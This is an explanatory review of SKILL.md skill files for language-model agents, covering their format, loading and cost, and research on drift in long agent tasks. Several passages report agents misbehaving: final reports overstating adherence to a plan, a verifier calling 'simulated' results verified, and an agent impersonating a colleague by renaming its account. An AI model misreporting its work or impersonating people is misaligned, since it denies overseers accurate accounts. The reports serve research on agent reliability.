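# Skill files for language-model agents: written procedures and their effect on drift in long tasks

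## What a skill file is and what it contains

A skill file is a written procedure that a language-model agent reads while it works. It lists the steps for one kind of task in order, the things the agent must not do, and the problems earlier users ran into, with their fixes. Programmers have written many of these files since late 2025, almost always named SKILL.md. They hope the files will help agents finish more tasks and keep to their plans over long jobs, instead of drifting away through steps that each seem reasonable.

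An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task and the latest result, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a file, and repeats this until it stops or reaches a limit. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions, supplies tools and files, and controls what the model sees at each step. Everything the model sees must fit into the context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) write one turn of the loop as L(q, M, o) → a, where the model L takes an instruction q, some stored text M and the current observation o, and returns an action a. A skill adds text to M and leaves L unchanged, so it requires no retraining, and anyone with a text editor can write one.

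Even a capable model may need written procedures. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many agent errors come from the process rather than any single action: the agent skips a step, takes two in the wrong order, or stops early. A model may be able to do the job in principle but still work out the procedure anew on every run, with a different result each time. With a skill, it only has to identify which procedure applies and follow it. Zhou and colleagues offer this mainly as theory, drawn from older work on how lists and maps help people think. Their argument gives a reason skills might help, but doesn't establish how much they do.

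### The folder and its header

The format comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares building a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. Agent Skills' public *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. The folder may also have a `scripts` directory for code the agent can run, a `references` directory for longer documentation, and an `assets` directory for templates, images and data files. SKILL.md opens with a short header of up to six fields, written in YAML, a plain notation for field names and values. The rest of the file contains instructions in ordinary Markdown text.

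| Field | Required | Content and limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name` | yes | Up to 64 characters: lowercase letters, digits and single hyphens; must match the folder's name |
| `description` | yes | Up to 1,024 characters: what the skill does and when to use it |
| `license` | no | Name of a licence, or of a licence file in the folder |
| `compatibility` | no | Up to 500 characters: products, software or network access the skill needs |
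| `metadata` | no | Any further pairs of names and values, such as author and version |
| `allowed-tools` | no | Tools the skill may use without asking; experimental |

The author may write anything below the header. Agent Skills recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases, and advises authors to keep the file under 500 lines. In what is called progressive disclosure, the agent sees only the name and description at first and opens the rest when a task calls for it.

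Anthropic's own skill for PDF documents uses most of this layout. Its SKILL.md refers to two other files, one of which covers only filling in forms, and the folder includes a Python script that extracts every form field from a PDF. The agent can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context window. Most public skills are much simpler, typically two or three pages of prose with no code attached. Of the 767,430 that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) downloaded for *SkillsBench*, 59.9% consisted of a single file, and the median SKILL.md was 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 1,200 tokens (the words and word-pieces that models process).

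### An invented example

The following SKILL.md is invented. Its task is to move a data table from one database to another.

```markdown
---
name: move-table
description: Moves one data table from a source database to a
  target database and checks the copy. Use when the user asks to
  move, migrate or transfer a table between databases.
---

# Move a table between two databases

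## Steps
1. Stop writes to the source table and count its rows.
2. Create an empty table with the same columns in the target database.
3. Copy the rows from the source table to the target table.
4. Count the rows in the target table and compare with step 1.
5. Delete the source table.

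## Rule
Never delete the source table before the row counts match.

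## Known failure
The copy stops with a lock timeout: another process is using the
same rows and the database has given up waiting. Empty the target
table, then copy again in batches of 10,000 rows.

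## Finished when
The target table has the row count from step 1, and the source
table no longer exists.
```

The file has the main parts, which makes it more complete than most real ones, though a careful database engineer would want more because equal row counts do not prove equal contents. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, read 238 SKILL.md files from popular code repositories, one per repository, and sorted their sections by purpose. Ordered steps appeared in 49.2% of the files and rules in 39.1%. Only 18.5% had a section on handling errors, and 12.6% had a checklist for reviewing the result before finishing. These shares are probably somewhat low, because Hong and colleagues classified whole sections by heading and could miss a warning in the middle of a numbered list.

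Skills vary a good deal in what they put under those headings. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the opening of the `web-artifacts-builder` skill, which has five numbered steps for building a web page, two of which call scripts in the skill's folder. The skill's description tells the agent not to use it for simple pages that fit in one file. Other skills consist mostly of professional conventions. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues maintain a library of 163 skills for research work (*Scientific Agent Skills*, 2026), and one of its rules is that a hundred cells from each of three mice make a sample of three, not three hundred. An agent that breaks this rule can still produce code that runs and a result that looks fine.

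### Tools, retrieved documents, system prompts and workflow memory

Several other things put abilities or text in front of a model, and it is easy to take a skill for one of them.

A tool is a single operation that the agent can call, such as a web search or a database query. In the example, one query tool might do all the counting, copying and deleting. It would delete the source table at step 1 just as it would at step 5, because the instructions on when to delete are in the skill. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), compares the difference to that between a system call and a library routine. Scripts make the distinction slightly less clear, because a skill folder can include code that the agent runs much as it would run a tool. But a skill does nothing without a harness. Li and colleagues describe a skill as neither model weights nor, by itself, an executable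 tool.

With retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents and pastes the best-matching passages into the context window. For the table move, it might find the database manual's page on lock timeouts, which explains what a lock is and perhaps which settings control the waiting time. But an agent in the middle of a copy needs to know that it should empty the target table and restart the copy in batches. Kassis and colleagues describe a skill as an authored procedure rather than a passage. Li and colleagues say that retrieval provides no procedural guidance, which seems too strong, since many manuals contain numbered steps. The firmer difference is that someone wrote the skill for an agent to act on and described when to use it.

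The system prompt is the text that the harness gives the model at the start of every session, whatever the task, and it holds directives such as "Answer in JSON". *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a directive with a procedure for restructuring web-interface code that enters the context only when the agent meets such code, and counts only the procedure as a skill. Many software projects also keep a file called AGENTS.md, which *@skills* (2026) describes as a cruder competing convention because the harness loads it in full with every message, even though it often contains deployment procedures and review checklists that would make good skills. Zhou and colleagues list AGENTS.md alongside SKILL.md as packaged procedure, but Badhe and colleagues' definition would exclude it because they require a skill to load on demand. The text of `move-table`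 could go in either file, but in AGENTS.md it would take up room in the context window during every conversation, including the many that have nothing to do with databases.

Workflow memory is the closest relative of a skill file. It gives the agent cleaned records of its earlier runs without anyone rewriting them as a skill. In the system of Wang and colleagues, which worked on websites, a model reads the record of a successful run and picks out routines likely to recur. It replaces particulars with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes a product name to fill in. Each routine has a one-line description and a series of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The harness adds these routines to M for later tasks on the same site. Such a record of a smooth table move would show the five steps in the right order. It would not show that deleting early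 is forbidden, because nobody deletes early in a smooth run, and it would also omit the lock timeout. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes the method more generally for learning only from successes, with no means of drawing lessons from failures or recoveries. A skill can include those lessons because its author can write down what went wrong in the past.

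### Three components and a formal definition

In a review of the field, Zhou and colleagues divide the know-how in a skill into three components. *Operational procedure* covers the structure of the task: its steps, their dependencies and the conditions for stopping. In `move-table` this means the five steps and the test for being finished. *Decision heuristics* are rules of thumb for choosing between courses of action, such as what to try first and when to back off. The example has one, the switch to batches after a lock timeout. *Normative constraints* rule out unacceptable ways of doing the job, even ones that would work. The rule about deletion is of this kind. It is needed because step 4 only requires the agent to compare the counts, and no other line in the file forbids going on to step 5 if they differ.

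Jiang and colleagues define a skill more formally as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). They write O for the set of things the agent can observe, G for the set of goals, H for the history of the run so far, A for the set of basic actions and Σ for the library of other skills.

| Part | Formal role | In `move-table` | What goes missing without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicability condition C | O × G → {0, 1}: does the skill fit this situation and goal? | The description, with its "Use when" | The skill cannot select itself |
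| Policy π | O × H → A ∪ Σ: what to do next, including calling another skill | The steps, the rule and the repair | Only a label remains, with nothing to carry out |
| Termination condition T | O × H × G → {0, 1}: is the skill over, successfully or not? | "Finished when" | Whatever called the skill cannot know when to resume |
| Interface R | Name, parameters and return values | The name, and little else | Other programs cannot call the skill |

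The first three parts come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Researchers there have long described a reusable behaviour, or "option", by the states in which it may start, a policy, and a condition for ending. Jiang and colleagues add the interface, which lets programs and other skills call a skill by name.

The example does not fully fit the definition. The condition T should also cover failure, but `move-table` has no rule for giving up if the copy times out even in batches. In practice, C is a judgement the model makes after reading the description rather than a strict yes-or-no function, and it can go either way on a vague request. R fits worst, because the header has no field for parameters or return values and the agent has to work out from the user's request which table to move and where. The format does not require a termination condition either,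 so a SKILL.md with only a name, a description and one paragraph of advice is valid. The definition is also not settled, since Badhe and colleagues use six components that include neither a termination condition nor a callable interface. The four-part version is still useful as a checklist of what a given file leaves to the model.

### From code libraries to an open format

Agent skills began as executable code, which helps explain the interface R. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that played Minecraft by writing programs. For each task GPT-4 wrote a program, the harness ran it, and error messages and reports from the game went back to the model for up to four rounds of correction. Once a second copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete, the program went into a library, indexed by a description of what it did. On each new task the harness fetched the five programs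 that matched best, and new programs could call old ones by name, as with `craftStoneShovel()`. Another agent, AutoGPT, solved none of four unfamiliar tasks on its own in three attempts each, but with Voyager's library it solved three of the four at least once. The test was very small, but the result suggested that know-how stored outside one agent could serve another. Workflow memories followed in 2024 and kept routines as annotated steps for the model to read and adapt. Anthropic published the SKILL.md format, which is built around plain instructions and makes code optional, on 16 October 2025 and released it as an open standard on 18 December. According to O'Reilly's *Agent skills work*, Microsoft adopted the standard in its VS Code editor and in GitHub, the code-hosting site, within weeks, and companies such as Atlassian and Stripe have since built or published skills for their own products.

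The number of public skills then grew very fast. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 in January 2026 and 2,014,000 in a later snapshot the same year, though the later total can count a skill more than once if it is listed in several places. The fullest count comes from Destefanis and colleagues, who found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. They regard this as a lower bound because they couldn't search private repositories and GitHub's search skips some public ones. A crawl for *@skills* in the same month found only 56,804, but it covered just the repositories in one popular registry. The 3.8 million files contain only 1,877,981 distinct texts, because the format has no package manager (software that installs and updates shared code) and developers reuse a skill by copying its folder.

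## How agents drift over long tasks

The term "strategic drift" has no settled definition. Here it means a run's gradual departure from the strategy its goal requires, through steps that each look reasonable. Several research groups describe something close to it under other names. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) use "silent semantic drift" for cases where an agent opens the wrong page or picks an unintended setting, and its later actions make sense given that mistake but no longer serve the user. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for an agent that confidently carries on while moving away from its original goal. Wei and colleagues distinguish drift from stalls, in which an agent repeats actions that change nothing. Their software can detect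 a stall from the agent's last few actions, but to detect drift it has to call a stronger model, which compares the screen with the user's request.

### Kinds of drift

*Goal drift* is a departure from the objective the agent started with. The latest direct measurements come from Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*. In their main test an agent manages a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news items and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. They score drift as

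GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_other the money in stocks that serve the rival one, and B_total the whole budget. The score runs from 0 (no drift) to 1. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. Menon and colleagues then gave the models a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took up the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Still, the result is a warning that a model can hold its goal in a fresh run and lose it when it takes over a bad one.

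*Commitment drift* means that an agent abandons its own plan. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, describes it as an intention missing from the agent's later contexts, and tested the idea by removing an agent's store of plans. In the invented example of the table move, an agent might plan to compare row counts, spend forty steps on lock timeouts, and then report success without counting the rows. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 11.5% of the reports describe an agent leaving the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user.

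Leaving a plan is not always a mistake, though. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents dropped about a quarter of their stated steps, and that doing so made no difference to whether a human later intervened. But when agents left the plan, their final reports described the work as closer to the plan than it was, so a person reading the report might not have known there was anything to correct.

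*Binding drift* means that an agent loses track of which object it is working on. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a customer's account, logs a note on it, updates its renewal date and emails its owner. After the first step, the instructions refer to the account only as "it" or "that account". If the database holds another account with the same name, the agent may change the wrong account's renewal date without triggering an error message.

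*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines *state drift* as acting on a stale or incomplete version of a fact when the current version is in the context window. The agent has the right object but outdated information about it. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks in a real desktop environment, gives an example. While an agent was processing purchase orders, a chat message overrode one of the rules, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted vendors. The agent treated the messages as irrelevant and kept following the old rules.

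Better search would not fix state drift. Fan and colleagues asked a model 306 questions with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. It got 36 wrong, and judge models from two families agreed that 16 of these errors (44%) were due to state drift. Human annotators used that label less often, so 44% is best read as an upper bound.

Finally, an agent can *narrow to small local improvements*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to combine several facts to answer a question. Its first search identified the actress it needed, but it then ran three more searches on the same film instead of moving on to the next fact. In scientific work, the equivalent is an agent that keeps tuning one idea and stops trying others. The paper classes the film case as goal drift because a temporary subgoal had displaced the overall goal,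 so these kinds of drift can overlap.

### The arithmetic of long chains

A small risk of failure at each step can become a large one over a long task. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, and a single failed step spoils the result. The chance of completing n steps without a failure is pⁿ. With p = 0.98 and n = 50, that chance is about 36%.

Agents sometimes catch their mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a failed step with probability r, the effective success rate per step rises to

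p′ = p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.98 and r = 0.5 this gives 0.99, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises to about 61%. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set pⁿ = 1/2 and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for any target rate s, with ln(s) in place of ln(0.5). When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the half-success length is roughly 0.69/(1 − p). Repair multiplies this length by about 1/(1 − r).

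| Success per step, p | Chance of repair, r | Effective rate, p′ | Success over 50 steps | Steps until success falls to half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 36% | 34 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 61% | 69 |
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.998 | 90% | 346 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a short test can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. Repairing errors can have the same effect and, unlike step accuracy p, depends heavily on what surrounds the model.

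### Why the steps are not independent

In real runs, agents are more likely to get a step wrong after a mistake, although the formula assumes that the chance stays the same. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each. In software engineering, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

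Some of that gap would appear even if steps were independent, because hard tasks contribute most of the wrong steps and so most of the pairs of wrong steps. But Rahman and colleagues also used language models to sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as expected if earlier mistakes cause later ones.

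In 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task, but recovery varied widely between kinds of work. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. The repair term r therefore seems to depend more on whether the environment can confirm a fix than on whether the agent notices its mistake.

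In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. These runs come closest to strategic drift, although the lack of a turning point doesn't prove that the strategy changed.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors can lead it to make more. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation, making some of them wrong. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too.

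The accuracy of Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which are trained to reason before answering, stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents run on models of this type, so earlier wrong answers probably cause less drift than they did in 2025. Errors can still persist in other ways. A corrupted file stays corrupted, and a false assumption in a plan keeps producing wrong actions, however well the model reasons about each one.

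### How success falls with length

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the number of steps directly. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on four synthetic tasks: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and following a hidden chain of links with a tool. In the chain task, each tool call reveals only the next link, so the agent cannot plan the route in advance. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links. With sixteen links, the best model succeeded 33% of the time and four models never succeeded.

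A geometric curve like pⁿ fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. A curve can look geometric overall even when accuracy per step changes, so the good fit does not show that steps are independent. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents that had made one error rarely recovered.

Mittal also tested whether success declines because of the number of steps or the amount of text. Shortening the history visible to the model made success fall faster as tasks grew. Putting all the operations into a single prompt lowered success from the start but left the rate of decline about the same. Mittal concludes that the number of steps is responsible. The first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because cutting the history also removes the agent's earlier working. Sinha and colleagues found that removing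 history helped their non-thinking models, perhaps because the old turns contained mistakes and little useful information.

Most of Mittal's models were small or already old, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. The paper's projections to real benchmarks are also unreliable. It derives 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

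*OSWORLD 2.0* tested stronger models on more realistic tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Every agent spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors. These were the leading models of mid-2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

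Comparing short and long tasks doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the work would take a human. Its success rate would then have a half-life, and it would reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

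*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 50 steps, almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks and the average is about 1.1%, although no run has become safer. The objection seems right. Finding out whether agents get worse during a task requires a record of each step, and the step records of Mittal and of Rahman and colleagues suggest that agents do get worse.

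### Where mistakes enter a run

The errors that cause a long task to fail can arise well before the failure is visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs, mostly from multi-agent systems, to the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from their main dataset, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a further 67% of the run. In 37 of these runs, the fault came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the later step acted on.

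In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, they acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. When agents replanned or retried, they typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, and no response fully removed the original error.

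In an example from another dataset, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The figures from Wang and colleagues are less reliable than those from Rahman and colleagues, because a language model did all of the Wang team's annotation and no human checked a sample. The step the model chose as the origin was within one step of the step humans marked as decisive in 59% of the runs where the team could compare them.

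### Locking in the wrong object

One defence against drift is to make the agent stick to its first choice. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested this for binding drift on 200 short workflows involving calendars, customer records, documents and support tickets. They ran eight models, from small ones to Claude Opus 4.5, and counted a wrong object only when the agent had chosen the right tool.

Without intervention, the agents switched to a wrong object in 18% of the workflows they had begun correctly. In workflows with at least three scored actions, the error rate rose from 3% over the first two actions to 28% at the third. A lock that kept the agent on the first object it chose eliminated this drift. The workflows contained many shared names and vague references, so the 18% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

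The researchers then planted a wrong object at the start. Across 1,280 runs for each defence, agents took 907 wrong actions with no defence and 2,746 with the lock. The undefended agents took fewer because they often found their way back to the right object. The lock had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.5, whose wrong actions rose from 52 to 442. Having a cheap second model re-read the original request before each action cut the total to 189, 79% fewer than with no defence.

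With checking, agents asked for unnecessary clarification 2,056 times, up from 743, and the share of workflows they completed correctly fell from 29.2% to 25.2%. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against persistence without checking, because locking in the first choice helps when that choice is right but spreads the error when it is wrong.

### What a written procedure could change

Commitment drift is the most promising target for a skill because the agent can return to the written steps after a long detour. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by coding agents under eight variations of a plan. Agents succeeded more often with a standard plan, and periodic reminders reduced violations of it. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, describes a general trade-off in which committing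 early to a plan keeps a run coherent but makes it fragile when something unexpected happens.

A procedure could also plausibly reduce narrowing by including a rule for when to stop searching and move on. It can reduce binding and state drift only indirectly, because its author cannot know which account a user will mean or what message will arrive halfway through. The author can still tell the agent to compare the account with the original request before changing it, and to read new messages before submitting. Such checks would work by raising r, provided that the agent carries them out and the environment contains something to check against.

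Goal drift is harder to fix with written instructions. Clear wording helped some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested. GPT-5-mini, for example, returned fully to its goal only when the instructions stated that its budget included the stocks it already held. But Qwen3-235B still drifted when it continued a run that had already gone badly, even though it was among the better models at obeying its instructions when a user message directly contradicted them. A skill adds more text to the same context, so a model may likewise follow the history instead of the skill.

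A written procedure probably can't prevent simple execution errors. In the running-total experiment, the models got the sum wrong even though they were given the correct next step at every turn.

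## How an agent finds and loads a skill

A written procedure can reduce drift in a run only if its text reaches the context window, and most of a skill library's text never does. Progressive disclosure keeps a skill's procedure on disk until the agent opens it. This saves a lot of context space, but the agent has to choose a skill before reading its procedure.

### From the list to the file

At the start of a session, the harness searches a few agreed folders, usually one in the project and one in the user's home directory, for subfolders that contain a SKILL.md. It reads each file's header and builds a list of skill names and descriptions. According to Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, each entry takes about 50 to 100 tokens. The list goes into the system prompt or the description of a tool for opening skills, with a short instruction to load a skill when the task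 matches its description.

Most harnesses then leave the choice to the model and do no keyword matching. When the model selects a skill as relevant, it opens SKILL.md with a file-reading tool or a special activation tool, and the full instructions enter the context window. Agent Skills recommends keeping these instructions under 5,000 tokens. A user can bypass the model's choice by naming the skill. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user types a slash followed by the skill's name.

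Any further files stay on disk and take up no space in the context window until the agent opens them. In an example from Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a user asks for a summary of a PDF, and the agent opens the PDF skill's SKILL.md but not its guide to filling in forms. When the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context window.

Once loaded, a skill's instructions stay in the conversation, but they can be lost during a long run. When the context window fills up, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary and then adds back the skills the agent has used. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, it restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total, starting with the most recent. An agent that has used six long skills can therefore lose the oldest one, possibly while still working on the task that skill was for. Agent Skills advises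 harness developers to exempt skill text from this kind of removal, because an agent that loses its instructions continues without any visible error.

### The cost of 100 skills

Suppose a library has N skills and the agent opens k of them. At the top of the official ranges, each entry in the list costs 100 tokens and each SKILL.md costs 5,000, so the totals are

with progressive disclosure: 100N + 5,000k

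without it: 5,000N

If an agent has 100 skills and opens one, progressive disclosure uses 15,000 tokens, compared with 500,000 for loading every skill in full. It saves tokens until the agent opens 98 of the 100.

Real skills are usually shorter than the maximum. Kassis and colleagues counted the tokens in their library of 163 research skills. The right-hand column below shows their averages scaled to a library of 100 skills.

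| Text in the context window | Official upper figures | At the averages of Kassis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 names and descriptions | 10,000 | 8,700 |
| The same, plus one SKILL.md | 15,000 | 11,700 |
| All 100 SKILL.md files | 500,000 | 296,000 |
| All 100 SKILL.md files and their reference files | no limit | 1.8 million |

Even the shorter files would overflow a window of 200,000 tokens if the harness loaded them all. Kassis and colleagues also counted the tokens needed for 46 example workflows, which name a median of ten skills. The full list and the SKILL.md files for the median workflow took up 24% of the window. Adding every reference file for those skills brought the total to 113%, so an agent still has to choose which reference files to load after it has found the right skills. These figures cover only the documents, and a real session also has to fit tool results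 and the conversation.

The list of skills can become too long. By default, Claude Code gives it about 1% of the context window. In a window of 200,000 tokens, that is roughly 2,000 tokens, enough for about 20 entries of 100 tokens each. Beyond the limit, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley describes having 84 skills installed and discovering by accident that five of them reached the model without descriptions. The files were fine, but the model had little basis for choosing them. Skills for rare events, such as restoring a damaged database, are the most likely to lose their descriptions, even though a user may need one badly once a year.

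### Why the description matters so much

The model usually chooses a skill by its name and description alone, before reading the steps below the header, so it may miss a skill whose steps fit the task. Agent Skills tells harness developers to leave out any skill without a description.

A poor description can make an agent miss a skill it needs or load one that doesn't fit. Both could happen with the invented `move-table` skill, whose description covers requests to "move, migrate or transfer a table between databases". If a user writes "put last year's orders in the archive", the agent may not load the skill, and it will then do the job without the rule about deletion. If another user wants a second copy of the customer table in a test database, the description looks like a good match, but an agent that follows the skill to the end will delete the original.

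Rewording the description often reduces one error but increases the other. Adding the word "copy" would catch more requests, but it would also make the accident with the customer table more likely. Stating what the skill is not for is safer. Kassis and colleagues do something similar in 33 of their descriptions, which refer the agent to a neighbouring skill for certain requests. They also compared the wording of all 13,203 pairs of descriptions in their library. Most pairs had little in common, and the most similar pair was for two chemistry toolkits, `datamol` and `rdkit`. An author can use similar wording to choose which pairs to check, though it doesn't prove that an agent would confuse the two skills.

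Claude Code lets a skill's author turn off automatic loading, so that only the user can start the skill. Anthropic recommends this for actions with serious consequences, such as deploying software. The user then has to remember that the skill exists.

### Choosing from a larger pool

One experiment in *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which mostly compares skills with workflow memory, tests what happens as a skill library grows. It uses SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with skills written for them. For each task, the researchers built pools of 5 to 100 skills. Every pool contained the annotated skill, which the benchmark pairs with the task, and the rest were random, similar or dissimilar skills. Two agents, one running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other GPT-5.4, then attempted the tasks with the whole pool available. A program searched each trajectory for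 the skills the agent had inspected or used.

As the pool grew from 5 to 100 skills, the annotated skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of all skills used. Task success hardly changed, from 36.4% to 39.3%.

The fall in the share of used skills that were the annotated ones looks worse than it is, because the share drops whenever an agent opens more files, even if the right one is always among them. With 100 skills in the pool, only 0.7% of the skills Gemini used were the annotated ones, yet it used the annotated skill in about 65% of runs. An agent that opened all 100 skills in 65% of its runs and none in the others would produce the same figures, since 0.65 × 1/100 is about 0.7%. The results for pools of 10, 20 and 50 also fit this pattern. Gemini may therefore have barely selected among the skills, or the program may have counted a listing of the skills folder as use. GPT-5.4 was more selective,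 with annotated skills making up 5.9% of those it used.

Jiang and colleagues also tested skill selection separately from the work. In one test, a program searched for the description closest in meaning to the task, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. In another, the agents picked the skills they would use but didn't carry out the task. The table shows how results changed from pools of 5 skills to pools of 100.

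| Other skills in the pool | Top search result was the annotated skill | Share of agents' picks that were annotated | Task success in the full runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 97.7% → 84.1% | 78.1% → 69.8% | 31.8% → 41.9% |
| Similar | 70.5% → 53.4% | 53.1% → 43.7% | 41.7% → 39.6% |
| Dissimilar | 96.6% → 93.2% | 78.9% → 77.8% | 35.7% → 36.4% |

Four similar skills harmed selection more than 99 random ones did, so someone maintaining a library would probably gain more from merging near-duplicates than from reducing the total number of skills. The success column is noisier. Success rose by ten points when 95 random skills were added, but the added skills are unlikely to have caused the rise, so differences of that size may well be chance.

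Jiang and colleagues conclude that using the annotated skill is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for success. Their figures clearly support the first claim. In pools of 100, the agents used the annotated skill in about 64% of runs but succeeded in only 39%, so they used it and still failed in at least about a quarter of all runs. The averages don't establish the second claim, because every successful run could have used the annotated skill. The claim is still very likely true, since agents solve many SkillsBench tasks with no skills at all and a related skill may contain the steps that matter.

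The success rate may have stayed flat because the agents found adequate substitutes for the skills, or because the skills contributed little in the first place. The experiment doesn't show which, because it had no runs without skills.

### When nobody has written a skill for the task

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task. They included runs without skills and made each successive setting closer to ordinary use.

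| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Benchmark's own skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

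In the most realistic setting, Claude scored three percentage points higher with skills than without, a difference of about eight runs out of 252, and the other two models did slightly worse with skills. The top row is a very high standard, though, because its skills fit the tasks more closely than most users' skills will. In one task, the agent has to find the days on which certain rivers flooded, and the three skills supply the programming interface to call, the web address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting the days.

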